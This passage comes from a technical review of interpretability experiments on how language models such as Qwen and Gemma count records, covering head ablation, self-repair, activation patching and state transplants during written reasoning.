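In Thinking mode, removing random heads affects the two outcomes very differently. Removing six random heads from Gemma raises next-item failures by only 6.7 points but makes 17 of 30 totals wrong. Because the random heads are matched by layer, these six come from the global-attention layers, which contain only 56 heads. For Qwen, removing 128 random heads makes 11 of 30 totals wrong.

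The persistent mask is a likely reason. After writing the last record, the model has to detect that the list is complete, end its reasoning and write the total with the heads still masked. Even if the mask had only a 0.5% chance of derailing the text at each token, it would derail 39% of continuations within 100 tokens.

Ablating the selected heads raised the rate of wrong totals by 100 points, the largest rise possible, because every unmodified run had the right total. Without this ceiling, the gap between selected and random heads (63 points in Qwen and 43 in Gemma) could have been wider. Gemma's next-item failures also reached the ceiling, rising from two of the ten unmodified runs to all ten ablated runs. The total was still correct in those two unmodified runs, so even without ablation the model can get the next item wrong and the total right.

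Next-item accuracy is the cleaner measure because the mask has had little time to act. In both models, targeted removal has a large effect on it that random removal doesn't reproduce. The percentages are rough because there were so few trials, but a difference between 60 and 10 points, or between 80 and 6.7, is hard to attribute to chance.

Shan and colleagues repeated the test with Thinking mode off and the models listing records as unnumbered bullets. Removing the selected heads raised next-item failures and wrong totals by 50 points each in Qwen, and by 100 and 70 points in Gemma. Wrong totals rose more than they did when random heads were removed, by 30 points in Qwen (95% interval 0 to 60) and 76.7 in Gemma (56.7 to 93.3). The Qwen result is weak evidence that the selected heads matter more to the total than random heads do. Qwen's random heads also came from any layer, rather than the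 same layers as the selected heads, because one layer had too few unselected heads.

These differences imply that random removal raised wrong totals by only 20 points in Qwen and lowered them by about 7 in Gemma, compared with rises of 36.7 and 56.7 in Thinking mode. A bullet list goes straight from the last record to the total, so the mask has less text to disrupt. The formats differ in other ways, but the contrast supports the idea that much of the effect of random removal in Thinking mode comes from continued generation.

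### The right city and the wrong total

Qwen's results for smaller sets of heads are harder to explain. It still writes the correct next record in at least nine of ten trials with up to 64 of the top heads removed, and in four of ten with 128 removed. But removing the top 64 heads already makes the total wrong in all ten trials, while removing 64 random heads leaves 86.7% of totals correct.

General fragility can't explain this, because removing random heads would then do similar harm. At least some of the 64 heads seem to matter for something that happens after the model writes the last record. Heads that normally find the next record may also help the model detect that none remains, so removing them could keep the list from ending properly. They may also read the written list when the model produces the total, which the targeted retrieval score doesn't measure. Or the text of the last item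 may be correct while its internal state lacks information that the model needs later.

Switching the heads back on right after the last record would help separate these possibilities. If the total were still wrong, the damage would already be in that record's states. If the total were right, a second test could supply the normal text up to "Total:" and remove the heads only at the answer query. Shan and colleagues report neither test for these heads, and they caution that a persistent mask doesn't isolate a single retrieval step.

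The sudden loss of next-item accuracy between 64 and 128 removed heads is also ambiguous. The model may depend on the heads ranked 65th to 128th, even though they attend less to the next record. Or either half of the set may be enough, so that accuracy falls only when both are removed. Shan and colleagues can't distinguish these cases because they always remove heads from the top of one ranking. Removing only the heads ranked 65th to 128th would distinguish them.

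Gemma appears to have much less redundancy. When only its top-ranked head, head 5 in layer 30, is removed, it gives the correct next record once and the correct total once in ten trials. Few of Gemma's heads can attend across the whole passage, so few could replace the one removed.

### Self-repair

Shan and colleagues removed small groups of Qwen's heads and found that some intact heads in later layers then attended more strongly to the next record. They suggested that these heads compensate for the missing ones but did not test whether this keeps the next record correct.

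McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the answer. The total effect is the change in that logit after the replacement, with all later layers recomputed.

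In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement should also disturb later layers. A later attention layer often took over part of the replaced layer's function, which is the "Hydra effect" of the title. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer was replaced. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

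In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same phenomenon for single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and its removal lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Self-repair varies widely from token to token, and the model sometimes predicts better without the head, so no fixed correction factor can recover a head's real contribution from an ablation.

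Part of this repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual vector by a number $S$ that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything that remains gets amplified. If no other component changes, the logit changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

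where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributed 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the loss has disappeared because of a 2% change in scale. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They advise against zero ablation partly because it changes the length of the vector most.

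Apparent repair can also come from a later component that normally cancels part of the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other head has taken over.

Such cancellation may be routine. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even during ordinary runs with nothing removed. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$ (exactly opposite directions would give $-1$). The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including earlier Qwen and Gemma models, and was most frequent on tokens such as numbers and punctuation marks, including colons. It could therefore plausibly occur at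 an answer query at the end of "Total:", though the paper tested neither Qwen3 nor Gemma-4.

For counting, these findings mainly limit what one can conclude from weak ablation effects. McGrath and colleagues even suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. To show that the later Qwen heads act as backups, one would have to remove a small group of top heads together with the later heads whose attention rises. If only the joint removal destroyed next-item accuracy, compensation would explain the weak effect of removing the top heads alone much better than irrelevance would.

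### Two tasks with little accuracy to lose

An ablation can also seem harmless because the model was already failing at the task. Shan and colleagues applied both kinds of head removal to their other two tasks, naming the *k*th of ten records and counting only the records in one category. They re-ranked the heads for each task.

For targeted retrieval, they measured only whether the model named the correct next record in its trace. The table shows this accuracy for the largest sets of heads tested, 128 in Qwen and eight in Gemma.

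| Task | Model | Unmodified | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k*th record | Qwen | 100% | 98.1% | 10.9% |
| *k*th record | Gemma | 97% | 87.9% | 44.7% |
| Category count | Qwen | 94.8% | 91.3% | 16.5% |
| Category count | Gemma | 69.4% | 53.6% | 17.6% |

Each row covers 79 to 94 passages, compared with ten traces in the main experiment, and the effects are clear. They are consistent with heads that find the next record regardless of what the question asks about it. But the heads were ranked separately for each task, so the results don't show that the same heads serve all three. Running the *k*th-record task with the city-counting heads removed would test that.

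When the models answer immediately, their accuracy is already low, so ablation can reduce it much less. Without ablation, Qwen names the correct *k*th record in 13% of cases and Gemma in 26%. They get the category count right in 25% and 29% of cases, respectively. Removing the broad retrieval heads lowers accuracy for some numbers of heads removed, but the difference from removing random heads is weak and inconsistent.

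The ablation could reveal even less than these low scores suggest. The experiment tests every position from one to ten equally often, so a model that always named the first record would score 10%, only three points below Qwen's 13%. In the category task, the correct counts are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in equal proportion, so a model that always answered "five" would score 20%. Removing all information about the count could therefore lower accuracy on this task by as little as five points in Qwen and nine in Gemma, if the model then always answered with one of those numbers.

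Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the low baseline limits what they can observe. A graded measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, could still detect the heads' contribution when the final answer is wrong with or without them. Passages with fewer records would also help.

### Removing a subspace from the answer state

Ablation can target directions instead of whole heads. This is useful at the answer query, where the residual vector carries the count along with everything else the model needs to write a reply. For the Non-thinking answer state, Shan and colleagues average the states for each total from one to ten and find the three directions in which these ten averages vary most. With the directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the ablated state is

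$$h'=h-UU^\top(h-\mu),$$

where $h$ is the original answer state and $\mu$ is the mean state in the data used for fitting. The columns have length one and stand at right angles to one another, so $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix and $U^\top h'=U^\top\mu$. Along the three chosen directions, every state now has the average value. In all other directions it stays the same. With two coordinates, $h=(9,3)$, $\mu=(5,1)$ and a single direction $U=(1,0)^\top$, the result is $(5,3)$.

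The method is mean ablation confined to three dimensions, which avoids the abnormal all-zero output. The ablated state still represents a count, however, because the average lies somewhere near the middle of the range. Ablation may therefore hardly change the state for a five-record passage but should change it a lot for a ten-record one.

Changing the state by the same amount in another direction might also disrupt the answer. The control therefore removes directions orthogonal to the count subspace, taken from differences among states with the same total. Shan and colleagues match the length of the removed vector to within 5%, which makes this a stricter control than removing random heads.

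The ablation test used 90 passages with two to ten records. In late layers of both models, removing the count subspace increased the error in the answer more than removing the control directions did, even after statistically correcting for testing many layers. The result also held on passages that the models had counted correctly before the ablation. This supports a causal role for the subspace, which the probe results alone could not establish.

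The error measure calls for some caution because it counts an unreadable answer as an error of ten, which is 500% of the true count for a two-record passage. A few garbled replies at small counts could raise the average considerably, and they would indicate a problem with writing an answer at all. In late layers, the subspace may also represent the digit the model is about to write rather than a count it still has to convert into a digit. In a related experiment, Shan and colleagues combined patching with ablation by restoring the records' states in a corrupted passage and then removing directions.

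### What an effect or a null result licenses

If removing a set of heads changes the count and removing matched controls does not, the model needs something in that set to keep its answer. This conclusion is limited to the replacement, token positions and range of counts tested. It also applies only to the set as a whole, and most of Qwen's 32 broad retrieval heads might contribute nothing. Switching them back on one at a time would show which ones restore the answer, although redundant heads would make the results harder to interpret. An effect of this kind also does not show that the heads carry a count.

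If ablating a component doesn't change the count, the researcher can conclude only that the rest of the network can produce the same count without it. That conclusion requires a task on which the model's accuracy could fall, and preferably a second ablation that is known to disrupt the task under the same conditions. It also depends on the number of trials. If the count stays the same in all ten trials, a true failure rate of up to 26% is still compatible with the result at the 95% level. To call the component irrelevant, the researcher must also remove its likely backups and find that the count still doesn't change.

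## Activation patching: exchanging states between runs

Ablation tests whether a model can keep its answer without a component, but researchers can rarely use it to predict which wrong answer will follow. Activation patching makes this prediction possible because the replacement state comes from a second run with a known count. If a state in a seven-record run carries the total, copying it into a three-record run should change the answer from three to seven.

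### Three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the procedure into three runs of the model. For the needle records, Shan and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original passage and the researcher stores its residual vectors at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, ordinary text of equal token length replaces the records and the researcher notes how the answer changes.
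3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted passage again. At one chosen layer, the researcher overwrites the vectors at the record positions with the stored ones, and the later layers then compute as usual.

If the patched run's answer is closer to the true count than the corrupted run's, the copied states were sufficient to restore at least part of the count. Repeating the patched run for every layer shows how this effect varies with depth. The researcher then copies corrupted states into the clean run to test whether the original states are necessary to maintain the answer.

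Patching results depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", and adding random noise to the vectors of those words. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the effect of patching feed-forward layers peaked in the middle layers, and the peak was two to five times as high after noise as after swapping. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing the information, and they found some evidence for this in GPT-2 small. Certain attention heads in that model copy the right name in sentences about two people, and normally put 0.58 of their attention on it. They treat the new right name the same way after a swap, but after noise they put only 0.26 of their attention on the right name and 0.21 on the other. The essay text used by Shan and colleagues avoids this problem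 because a passage without records is normal input.

### Measuring recovery

A written answer changes only in whole steps, so it can hide a partial recovery. Shan and colleagues instead compute an expected count from the model's probabilities,

$$E=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{10} n\,p_n}{\sum_{n=1}^{10} p_n},$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that the model writes the number $n$ and then stops. Requiring the stop keeps "1" from collecting the probability that belongs to "10". With $N$ records in the clean passage, the normalised error reduction is

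$$e_{\text{restore}}=\frac{|E_{\text{corrupt}}-N|-|E_{\text{restored}}-N|}{N}.$$

For the reverse patch, they measure how much the error grows relative to the clean run, again divided by $N$. For example, if a ten-record passage has an expected count of 2 when corrupted and 7 after restoration, the error falls from 8 to 3. Dividing that drop of 5 by the ten records gives a reduction of 50%.

This percentage is a share of the true count, but it is easy to misread as a share of the possible recovery. If the model's expected count on the clean passage was only 8, the patch recovered five of a possible six units, or 83%. Zhang and Nanda scale their logit difference (the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one) so that 1 means full recovery. A score of 0.5 on that scale means half the possible recovery, which is a much weaker result.

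The correct answer for a corrupted passage is zero, which $E$ excludes. Even if the model answers "0" with near certainty, $E$ depends on how the small remaining probability is spread over one to ten. If all of it fell on "1", the average error over passages with one to ten records would be

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{N=1}^{10}\frac{N-1}{N}\approx 71\%.$$

Patching could then reduce the error by at most 71 points on average, and by less if the model miscounts the clean passages.

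The choice of metric can change which components seem to matter. Two heads in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by swapping words, they detected both heads with the logit difference but only one with the probability of the right name. That probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching either head could lower it by at most 0.03, which hardly stands out from the variation among other heads. Heimersheim and Nanda add that raising a logit by 2 can increase the probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability.

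They generally prefer the logit difference, but a patch can improve this metric just by damaging the model. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, and damage that flattens the probabilities removes that preference. The expected count has a similar weakness. Equal probabilities for all ten numbers give $E=5.5$, so if the corrupted run's expected count is always 1, flattening could cut the error on a ten-record passage from 90% to 45%. Averaging the error over all ten counts protects against this mistake, because flattening would also raise the error on a one-record passage from 0 to 450%. The average error would rise from 71% to 90%.

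### Restoring the records

Shan and colleagues patched whole needle spans in 100 held-out passages with one to ten records. At layer 1, the effect was 47% to 50% in both models and both directions. It shrank with depth and stayed below 5% after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma.

The large effect at layer 1 is almost unavoidable, because hardly any information has left the records at that point and restoring their states nearly recreates the clean passage. The size of the effect therefore reflects the metric's ceiling more than the model's behavior. The decline across later layers is more informative, since it shows when the rest of the network stops depending on the states at the record positions. Once later positions have read a record, restoring or corrupting its state no longer affects the answer.

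Patching only the last token of each record barely changes the count, with restoration staying within 1.5 points of zero. Probes could roughly read the running index from these tokens, but the index there is evidently not enough to restore the count. The information the model uses may be spread over the whole record, or the heads may need to identify the city and the score before they attend to the record. The published endpoint result covers only restoration, so corrupting the last tokens in a clean run might still disrupt the count.

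The comparison also confounds position with size, because a whole-record patch replaces about twenty vectors per record and an endpoint patch replaces one. To control for size, Shan and colleagues restored equally large regions of ordinary text, which also changed the error by no more than 1.5 points. This control is weaker than it looks because the ordinary text is the same in both runs. Its states differ only through the influence of the records, so at shallow layers the patch copies vectors almost identical to the ones it replaces. Applying random changes of the same length at the record positions would be a stricter test.

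Most of Qwen's broad retrieval heads lie in layers 22 to 29, and in the depth profile the records' states lose their influence just as these heads begin to read them. Heads in layers 25 to 29 must therefore contribute little by reading the records directly.

Gemma's results are harder to explain. Its selected heads lie in layers 30 to 36 and reuse keys and values that the model computed at layer 24. Replacing the records' states at layers 19 to 22 changes those keys and values, so it should change the heads' input, but it moved the expected count by less than 5%. Removing six of the heads changed the written count by 24.7% of the true value. The two experiments used different ranges of counts and different measures, which may account for some of the gap. The rest probably arises because the heads get their useful input from other tokens that picked up record information earlier, or because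 zeroing the heads does harm unrelated to the records. Either way, the heads' attention to the needles would be a poor guide to what they contribute.

### Transferring the answer state

Shan and colleagues run the model on two intact passages with different totals, copy the full residual vector at the answer query from one run into the other at one layer, and check whether the model then writes the source passage's count. They use only pairs in which the model counted both passages correctly, which leaves 24 directed pairs for Qwen and 26 for Gemma, with totals from zero to six. When they patch the final layer, the answer matches the source count in 23 of 24 pairs for Qwen and all 26 for Gemma.

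That result is nearly guaranteed, because almost no computation remains after the last layer. Qwen's one failure presumably arose after the first token of the answer, when the model again processed the target's own states. A patch at this depth copies the source run's answer whether or not it is correct. In a small transformer that Shan and colleagues trained to give counts immediately, final-layer patches reproduced the source run's answer every time, but that answer was the true count in only 17.2% of cases.

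They ran two controls, copying in either the run's own state or a state from a third passage with the same total as the target. Neither ever produces the source passage's count, which at the final layer is as predictable as the matches. The same-total control is more useful at earlier layers, where it rules out the possibility that a state from any other passage would push the answer towards the source passage's count.

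The layer at which transfer begins is more informative than its final value. In the first layers, the state at "Total:" can hold little more than the request for a number. Patching it there does not change the answer, because later heads still read the target's own passage. When patching starts to transfer the source's count, the patched state already contains enough information to outweigh whatever the remaining layers collect from the target. If transfer began in Qwen only after layers 22 to 29, it would support the claim that the broad retrieval heads deliver the count. If it began earlier, that would mean the count reached "Total:" by another route.

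Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, observed such a change with depth on a simpler task, where a model picks an item of a given kind from a list. Patching a layer near the output copies the source run's decision, while patching an earlier layer transfers only the criterion, such as "is a fruit", which the model still has to apply to the list in its own prompt.

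Shan and colleagues also searched on five seeds for layers and patch types that transferred the count well, including patches that replaced every layer from some point onwards, and then tested their choices on other seeds. The answer matched the source in 1,628 of 1,686 trials for Qwen (97%) and 1,809 of 1,884 for Gemma (96%). The effect is therefore reliable for counts the models get right, but it doesn't show whether the copied state represents the number of records or a plan to write a particular digit. Asking the target run for one more than the number of records could distinguish the two. If the copied state carried the count seven, the answer would be eight, but if it carried the plan to write "7", the answer would still be seven.

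### Restoring and removing in one run

The experiments so far test one location at a time. To connect them, Shan and colleagues combined patching with removal in a serial test:

1. They started from the corrupted passage and restored the needle states at layer 9 in Qwen or layer 10 in Gemma.
2. In the same run, they removed three directions linked to the count from the retrieval stage, which consists of seven heads in layer 24 of Qwen and two in layer 30 of Gemma.
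3. In other runs, they instead removed three such directions from the answer state, at layer 30 in Qwen and layer 38 in Gemma, or removed both sets.

The control was to remove components of the same length in directions orthogonal to the ones being tested. Compared with this control, removing the retrieval directions raises the error by 12.6 points in Qwen and 9.8 in Gemma, and removing the answer directions raises it by 53.9 and 52.0 points.

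The information that the patch restores thus depends on both later stages. If retrieval also works through the answer state, removing the retrieval directions should increase the error less once the answer directions are gone. In an invented example, the error is 20% with only control removals, 32% without the retrieval directions, 74% without the answer directions and 76% without either. Removing the retrieval directions adds 12 points when the answer directions are intact but only 2 when they are removed, an interaction of $2-12=-10$ points. Shan and colleagues found a negative interaction, as expected if information passes from the records through retrieval to the answer.

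A ceiling on the error would also predict this. Once the answer no longer depends on the passage, further removals can add little error, whichever route they affect. The joint removal leaves slightly more error than restoring ordinary text in place of the records, so it does more than cancel the patch. This may be partly because the method replaces the count with an average value. By the arithmetic above, answering 5.5 every time gives an average error of 90%, compared with 71% for answering 1 every time.

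The retrieval effect is also small compared with the 47 to 50 points that the records contribute at layer 1. Even if restoring the records has less effect by layer 9 or 10, much of the count may reach the answer through other heads or directions. A stricter test of mediation would restore the records while holding every broad retrieval head at its output from the corrupted run. The share of the recovery that disappeared would measure how much those heads mediate, and the rest would have bypassed them.

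### Heads that count down

Patching can locate a mechanism more precisely when the information moves in clear steps. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a sentence with a given length and last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model has to track how many words remain.

The researchers paired prompts that requested the same last word but different lengths, and kept only pairs for which the model's two sentences began identically. Suppose the target prompt asks for ten words and the source prompt for seven. The researchers stop the ten-word sentence after its sixth word and copy states from the seven-word prompt into the request in the ten-word prompt. If these states carry the length, the model should now be more likely to end the sentence, and the logit of the requested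 last word, "telescope", should rise.

At the token "-word", which follows the number in the request, the patch begins to work at around layer 4 and almost stops working after layer 18. The length evidently reaches this token at about layer 4 and last moves from it to later words at layer 18. Unlike the patch's effect at the needle spans, the effect here has a clear start as well as an end, because the length is not present at "-word" from the outset.

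Attention heads in layer 18 must read from "-word". Dunefsky and colleagues measured how much each head writes from that token into the sentence, and only three stand out. One is strongest fairly early in the sentence, another starts to write strongly around the middle, and the third peaks at the very end. Their combined output grows as the target length approaches, so the researchers call them countdown heads. They picked these heads by the size of their output and report no experiment that patches or removes them one by one, so the patching evidence covers the token and the layer but not the individual heads.

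The model can also infer the length. In a second experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length, each closed by a delimiter, and the model had to predict where a third would end. The researchers replaced all activations at the two closing delimiters with those from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then ended the third string close to the shorter length, nearly as accurately as if it had read the shorter strings.

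Patching a single token at the end of each string was enough here, but patching the last token of each needle was not. The delimiter intervention was stronger because it replaced the token's state at every layer, whereas Shan and colleagues patched one layer at a time. The tasks also differ, because a closing delimiter summarizes one short string just before the model needs its length, while the last token of a needle would have to summarize records spread over thousands of tokens.

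Within the countdown heads, keys that encode the target length and queries that encode the current position lie on matching curves, so attention tends to be strongest where the two agree. Gurnee and colleagues found this arrangement for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It suits a task where the model compares its progress with a known final number. A model asked how many records a passage contains has no such number, so the countdown heads cannot do that task unchanged.

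### Filter heads

Sen Sharma and colleagues come closer to the counting question. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model six tasks that require it to find the items of a certain kind in a short list and then, for example, name one, name the last or count them.

The researchers patched the query vectors of attention heads, which determine what a head attends to. If the query from a prompt asking for a fruit is patched into a prompt asking for a vehicle, the head attends to the fruit in the new list. Patching one head often changed the answer little because other heads counteracted it. The researchers therefore trained a selection over all heads to find a small set that was effective when patched together. When the task was to name one item, patching the 79 selected heads, which they call filter heads, made the model prefer the item that fitted the source prompt's question in 86.3% of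 cases.

Exchanging full answer states can copy the answer itself between runs. A query patch can avoid this because a query need not contain the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues checked this with source lists in which no item fitted the question, so there was no answer to copy. The patch still worked in 80% of cases.

Counting fits the scheme poorly. Filter heads identified on the selection tasks fail to transfer the criterion when the task is to count matching items. Heads identified on the counting task partly work for selection, so the tasks seem to share some mechanisms for finding items. The difference was even larger when the researchers prevented each task's selected heads from attending to anything except the start of the text. On prompts the model had originally answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5% for naming one item but only to 89.8% for counting. They conclude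 that counting probably requires further circuits for aggregation, which they have not identified.

The small loss in counting could also mean that backup heads find the items when the selected ones cannot. Still, the experiment gives reason not to treat a set of heads that finds the right records as an explanation of how the model adds them up. The same caution applies to the broad retrieval heads, which researchers selected by where they attend.

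When the question comes before the list, patching the filter heads' queries has almost no effect. The model instead seems to mark each item as a match or not while reading it. When the researchers marked a wrong item as a match, the model chose that item. Shan and colleagues' prompts state the task both before and after the passage, so a model could mark the records while reading them, search for them at the end, or do both.

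### More than the count

Every patched run combines states that never occur together in normal processing. When the researcher restores a record at layer 10, the states of the surrounding essay text still come from a passage without that record. Later layers may handle this combination badly, so a failed restoration is weak evidence about normal processing. A successful restoration is stronger evidence, provided the answer changes to the predicted number.

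Full states also contain information besides the count. A record's states include the city and its score, and the answer state may include the digit the model is about to output. In their experiments on reasoning traces, Shan and colleagues compared patches of different extent without matching how much each one changed the activations, so a wider patch may work better partly because it changes them more. Exchanging only a few directions may reduce these problems, but it can produce an effect that the unmodified model never shows.

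Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Suppose a state has just two coordinates. The first equals the number of records, but no later component reads it. The second strongly affects the answer, but it is always zero in normal runs. A ten-record run has the state $(10,0)$ and a three-record run has $(3,0)$. Copying the whole state changes nothing, since later components ignore the first coordinate. Now copy only the part that lies along the diagonal direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

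$$(3,0)+\big[v\cdot(10,0)-v\cdot(3,0)\big]\,v=(6.5,\,3.5).$$

The patch makes the second coordinate nonzero, and the answer changes. This coordinate is normally unused, but the patch activates it through a difference that normally has no effect on the answer. The answer changes more when the counts differ more, so the diagonal can be mistaken for a count direction.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argue that under Makelov and colleagues' definition, even intuitive and desirable explanations can qualify as illusions, and that the cases found in practice result from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The first objection has merit, because almost any direction in a real network has some part that does not affect later layers, and finding such a part does not show that the rest is normally inactive. The example still shows why a successful patch along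 a chosen direction needs a further check, such as testing whether the part that does affect later layers varies with the count in unmodified runs.

Exchanging complete answer states avoids this problem because the model itself produced the copied vector. The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output. Shan and colleagues instead chose their answer directions by how the average states vary with the total. In the two-coordinate example, that method would select the first coordinate, and removing it would correctly have no effect.

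## How a count is kept during written reasoning

In Thinking mode, a patched state can affect later output through the text the model writes as well as through the layers above it. If a patch makes the model write "Beijing" instead of "Seoul", the model may select its next record by attending to that word, even if the patched state has no further effect. As with ablated heads, we then can't tell from a wrong final total which step went wrong.

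A model that has written "6." can write "7." next because seven follows six, without any internal record of its progress. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes written steps as external memory for the model's computation, but cites evidence that models run several reasoning pathways in parallel. A number in the text might therefore duplicate a count the model keeps internally. To detect an internal count, researchers need traces without numbers and an outcome that follows soon after the intervention.

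### Moving progress along the list

Shan and colleagues designed a transplant test of this kind for lists of ten records, using the unnumbered traces they had also probed. The prompt for Gemma-4-E4B's traces prohibited ordinal words and running subtotals as well as numbers. Neither model's final answer had to be correct.

In the forward version, the list might stop after its fifth record. The researchers overwrite the internal states of that fifth trace item with those of the sixth, taken from a point where the list already includes it. The text still ends with the fifth record, so the model would normally write the sixth next. If it treats the patched states as a sign that six records are done, it should skip the sixth and write the seventh.

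Qwen wrote the seventh record (or the equivalent record at other positions) in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 21 of 30. When the researchers reinserted the item's own states instead, Qwen did so in 0 trials and Gemma in 2. Each model's 30 trials used ten lists, each tested with the fourth, sixth and eighth items as the source.

The backward version inserts the sixth item's states into the seventh item. The model should then write the seventh record again, even though that record is the last item on the list. Qwen did so in 29 of 30 trials and Gemma in 22 of 30, and neither did so in the controls.

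Shan and colleagues repeated both versions on the unnumbered bullet lists that the models write with Thinking mode off. The table shows how often the first record after the patch was the predicted one and, in those cases, how often the model continued correctly without another patch.

| Test | Qwen, first record | Qwen, next record | Gemma, first record | Gemma, next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
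| Thinking, forward | 24/30 | 24/24 | 21/30 | 20/21 |
| Thinking, backward | 29/30 | 5/29 | 22/30 | 18/22 |
| Bullet list, forward | 25/30 | 24/25 | 21/30 | 19/21 |
| Bullet list, backward | 29/30 | 22/29 | 21/30 | 17/21 |

The first record after the patch is the important result because it contradicts the visible text. The near-perfect continuation after a forward jump is weaker evidence, because once the model has written the seventh record, it could produce the eighth just by finding the record that follows the last city on the list.

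Qwen is the exception. After repeating a record in Thinking mode, it moved on to the next one in only 5 of 29 cases. Shan and colleagues suggest that the repetition leads it to recheck or restart the list, though they didn't test this. The bullet results fit their suggestion. Qwen continued correctly in 22 of 29 cases when the bullet prompt asked for each record once and prohibited any other text, which left little room for rechecking.

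The patch acts at a single layer, 19 in Qwen and 21 in Gemma, which the researchers chose because a probe read the running index best there. They considered only the first 22 layers of Gemma because its last layers reuse keys and values from earlier ones, so a patch there could not reach later tokens in the same way. Since the sixth item normally comes later in the text than the fifth, they deleted some essay text from the prompt to give both items the same absolute position. The control runs included the same deletion, so it can't explain the jump. The results come only from complete, orderly lists. Gemma produced a suitable bullet list for only three of the ten standard test passages, so the researchers replaced the other seven with passages from a reserve.

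### A count or a bookmark

The main objection is that a trace item's states also contain the city and its score, which a model could use to keep its place in the passage without counting. It would find the record for the last city it had listed and go on to the next one. If the sixth record is about Lima, the transplanted states contain "Lima", and the model would go on to the seventh record because it follows Lima's. The bookmark and counter explanations therefore predict the same first record in both directions.

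The effect of patch size is also ambiguous. Replacing the whole item worked better than replacing its last four tokens or only its last token, in both models and both directions. This could be because the model needed the city's name, which usually comes early in the item, but a larger patch may also work better simply because it changes the states more.

Position may also still be a factor. The deletion gave the two items the same absolute position, but the sixth item still followed five items and the fifth only four. The sixth item's states could reflect the length of the list so far without representing a number that the model uses as a count.

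Taking the source states from a different passage would distinguish a count from a bookmark. Suppose Lima is the sixth record in the source passage and the third in the target passage. After the transplant, a model that follows a count should write the target's seventh record, while one that follows a bookmark should write the fourth.

Shan and colleagues scored only the cities, but the final totals could also help show whether a model carries a count or counts the items at the end. A forward transplant makes the list skip one record, so it ends with nine items. The reported total would then be ten if the model carries a count and nine if it counts the items at the end. Generation stopped after 96 tokens, which cut off every Qwen run, but 21 of Gemma's 30 forward runs in Thinking mode ended before that limit.

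Dai and Fan avoided the problem of content by using identical letters. They replaced the states of the last eight to twelve items in one sequence with those from a sequence of a different length, starting at an early layer, and then added more letters. The model's immediate answer exactly matched a count continued from the other sequence's total in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma-4-26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Inserting states from a sequence with the same count changed nothing. Since there were no city names to mark the model's place, the patch must have transferred progress of some kind, whether count or position. However, the models were reading a sequence rather than writing a list, and the exact prediction held in only about half of the cases.

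Written reasoning can also undo a transplant. In another experiment, Dai and Fan had Gemma-4-26B track objects through a short history of swaps, and replaced its internal states at the last swap with those from a different history. When the model answered immediately, its answers matched the other history on 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the condition, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit. With reasoning on, the model reread the written history and undid the transplant in 38 of 39 cases. An internal state can therefore control the next few words without affecting the final answer, if the model can work out the answer again from the text. In the city lists, a model could use the passage to notice a skipped record, but it has little opportunity to do so in 96 tokens.

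### Blanking the passage or the trace

The transplant concerns how the model continues its list. To find out where the final total comes from, Shan and colleagues supplied the finished trace and, while the model produced its answer, set the internal states to zero for either the records in the passage or the entire trace. They did this at every layer, including the initial vectors, and kept all positions unchanged. The table gives the number of correct totals on 100 passages with one to ten records each.

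| Format | Model | Unmodified | Passage records blanked | Trace blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Qwen | 97 | 97 | 1 |
| Thinking | Gemma | 70 | 70 | 15 |
| Bullet list, Thinking off | Qwen | 100 | 91 | 12 |
| Bullet list, Thinking off | Gemma | 79 | 62 | 30 |

In Thinking mode, once the written trace is complete, it is evidently enough for the models, and they no longer need the original records. The blanking began with the initial vectors, so neither the surrounding essay text nor the trace could pass on information from the records.

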